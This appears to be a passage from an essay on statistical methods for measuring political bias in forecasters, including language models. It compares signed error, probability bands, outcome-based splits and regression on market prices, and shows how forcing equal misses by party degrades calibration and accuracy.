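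The difference also grows with the Brier score, so a less accurate model will have a larger difference on the same questions. Ranking models by this difference therefore partly ranks them by accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove a general version of this in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. For predictions that are calibrated overall, a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance between them equals the Brier score multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Reducing one kind of unfairness without improving accuracy therefore increases the other.

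Forecasters of extreme weather and financial crises have the same problem, because people tend to judge them only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all the outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the best one. But on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. In the same way, a pundit who always exaggerates the left's chances will look like the best forecaster to anyone who examines only the races the left won.

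That simulation used numerical outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and equal errors are sometimes compatible for such outcomes, which could include vote shares. But selecting cases by their result can evidently still mislead.

Turning probabilities into calls can reverse the apparent bias. If the forecaster in the first example calls each contest for whichever side is above 50%, it correctly calls all 30 of the left's wins but gets 20 of the right's 70 wins wrong. It therefore appears to underrate the right when judged by its calls and the left when judged by the size of its misses, though it underrates neither. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that decisions based on calibrated probabilities can sometimes have equal error rates. This may interest a newsroom that wants its calls to be even-handed, but it doesn't help determine whether the probabilities are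 biased.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) suggests that equal false positive rates seem important partly because they sound like calibration. It's easy to confuse the share of winning Republicans who had been given a low chance by a model with the share of Republicans given a low chance who went on to win. Only the second share can show that the model gave them too low a chance.

### The economics test again

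The comparison of language models with published economic findings in effect splits the models' accuracy by which side the result favored. Lee and colleagues found that closed models were 8.5 points more accurate when the published result favored intervention, as 57.7% of the results did, than when it didn't. But the models' directional error score averaged only +2.3 on a scale from −100 to +100.

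Both figures can be right because the findings are split unevenly between the two sides. Closed models made about 273 errors each on the 878 findings. If those errors had been divided equally between the sides, the error rate would have been 27% (136 / 507) on the intervention side and 37% (136 / 371) on the market side.

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 8.5 points | 14.2 points |
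| Gap if the same number of errors had fallen equally on both sides | 9.9 points | 12.7 points |
| Directional error score | +2.3 | +7.3 |

The closed models' gap is slightly smaller than equal numbers of errors would have produced, and the open models' gap is slightly larger. This comparison is rough because the models chose one of four answers instead of giving probabilities, and some of their wrong answers matched neither side's view.

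Given the accuracy gap, a user who asks one of these models about a policy is more likely to get a wrong answer when the evidence favours markets than when it favours intervention. That matters to anyone who relies on the models for policy advice, whatever the cause. But only the directional error score can show whether the models overpredict interventionist results.

The gap barely shrank when Lee and colleagues matched equal numbers of findings from the two sides. This matching would not have removed an effect of unequal base rates, because they balanced the set using the published results, and discarding findings from one side at random doesn't change the error rate on those that remain. The gap would therefore have remained whether or not the models were biased.

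The same thing happens in the 100-question example. If a researcher randomly drops 40 of the right's 70 wins, each side has 30 wins, and the average misses are still about 0.40 and 0.17. The tilt goes from zero to (−0.40 + 0.17) / 2 = −0.11, so balancing the set after the outcomes are known makes an unbiased forecaster look strongly biased towards the right.

### Better comparisons

A researcher can balance a set of questions fairly by using only what was known before the results. For example, they could pair each race in which the market gives the left a 30% chance with one in which it gives the left 70%. A calibrated forecaster who knows at least as much as the market should then have about equal errors for left and right, apart from chance. This design tests whether a model treats the left's favourites and underdogs like the right's. It also keeps general caution from being mistaken for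 political bias, because a model that pulls every forecast towards 50% will underrate both parties' favourites equally.

A second option is to calculate the tilt separately within bands of forecast probability, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. Lerch and colleagues explain that this works, while splitting by outcome doesn't, because calibration concerns outcomes given the forecast. A good forecaster should therefore be calibrated at every level of the forecast, but no comparable standard exists for forecasts given the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also advises grouping forecasts by value and averaging the outcomes in each group.

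In the 100-question example, the tilt is zero in both bands. Suppose the forecaster had instead said 0.1 on the hopeless questions and 0.5 on the others. The overall tilt would still be zero, but the errors would be +0.1 in one band and −0.1 in the other. Bands can also show where in the range a known bias occurs. The three models that Spiro tested were overconfident in the middle, where fewer than half of the events they put near 50% happened. But using bands requires more questions, because dividing a set into five equal bands makes the standard error in each about 2.2 times that of the whole set.

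When few questions have resolved, it is more practical to use regression to fit a line that predicts the model's forecast from a reference forecast, such as the market's. The line's height where the market is at 50% gives the model's lean in an even contest, and its slope shows whether the model is more cautious than the market.

Suppose the market gives the left an average chance of 0.30 and the model gives it 0.36. This looks like a lean of six points. If the fitted line is

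model = 0.52 + 0.8 × (market − 0.50)

then the model gives the left 0.52 when the market is at 0.50, a lean of only two points. The other four points come from caution, because the model moves only 0.8 points for each point the market moves, and the left was usually behind.

The result still depends on market prices, which Khandoga and colleagues used as their reference because three captures were too few to test anything. When the models read English-language news and other material, their forecasts of Russian captures averaged 3.4 points above the market, but the market was already 3.5 points too high. Compared with the actual outcomes, the models' forecasts were therefore probably closer to seven points too high.

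| Comparison | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error over all questions | Does the model overrate one side on this set? | Opposite errors can cancel |
| Signed error within probability bands | Does it overrate one side at each level of confidence? | Needs many questions in each band |
| Misses by winner, on a set balanced in advance | Does it treat equally strong contenders on both sides alike? | Fails if the researcher balances the set by results |
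| Regression on a reference forecast | Does it favour one side more than the market does in an even contest? | Takes on the market's own tilt |
| Misses by winner, on any other set | How well does it tell the left's wins from its losses? | Mixes political bias with the base rate |

The average signed error should be the main measure of political bias, with bands added when there are enough questions. The split by winner is useful for judging how well a calibrated forecaster distinguishes wins from losses. Such a forecaster's average forecast is higher when the left wins than when it loses, and the difference is larger for forecasters that tell the two apart better. The difference equals V / (q(1 − q)), which is 0.43 in the example.

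### What equal misses would cost

A developer under pressure to look even-handed could still make a model's misses equal for left and right. In the 100-question example, the least harmful way is to raise the forecasts from 0 and 0.6 to about 0.08 and 0.74.

| | Honest forecasts | Forecasts with equal misses |
|---|---|---|
| When the left has no chance | 0 | 0.08 |
| When the left has a 60% chance | 0.60 | 0.74 |
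| Miss when the left wins | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Miss when the right wins | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.132 |
| Tilt | 0 | +0.11 |

In this example, requiring equal misses for left and right creates the bias that the test is meant to detect. A forecaster who had no political bias now overrates the left on every question, and the Brier score gets 10% worse.

When the two groups consist of separate questions, it's sometimes possible to equalise the misses and stay calibrated, but only by discarding information. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing randomly chosen predictions for the easier group with that group's base rate. If Hedden's first room contains Democratic bills and the second Republican ones, with "heads" meaning that a bill passes, a calibrated model misses the successful Democratic bills by 0.31 on average and the Republican ones by 0.48. To equalise these, it would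 have to replace 89% of its forecasts for Democratic bills with 0.5. Its Brier score over all the bills would rise from 0.198 to 0.240, barely better than always answering 0.5, and its forecasts for Republican bills would not improve.

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing, or using, very little. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's risk scores can be calibrated for every group even though it denies loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas. Similarly, a model could use the details of each Democratic bill but give every Republican bill the average chance of passing for that party's bills. Its forecasts would have no tilt overall or in any probability band, but they would be almost useless to anyone following the Republican bills.

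Comparing the model's Brier scores for the two parties' bills isn't enough to show that it forecasts one party's bills less skilfully, since those bills may be harder to predict. A researcher would need to compare the model with a good reference forecast, such as a prediction market's, on each party's bills. If the model nearly matches the market on Democratic bills but does much worse than it on Republican ones, people who follow Republican bills get less useful forecasts, even though the model's errors favour neither party.
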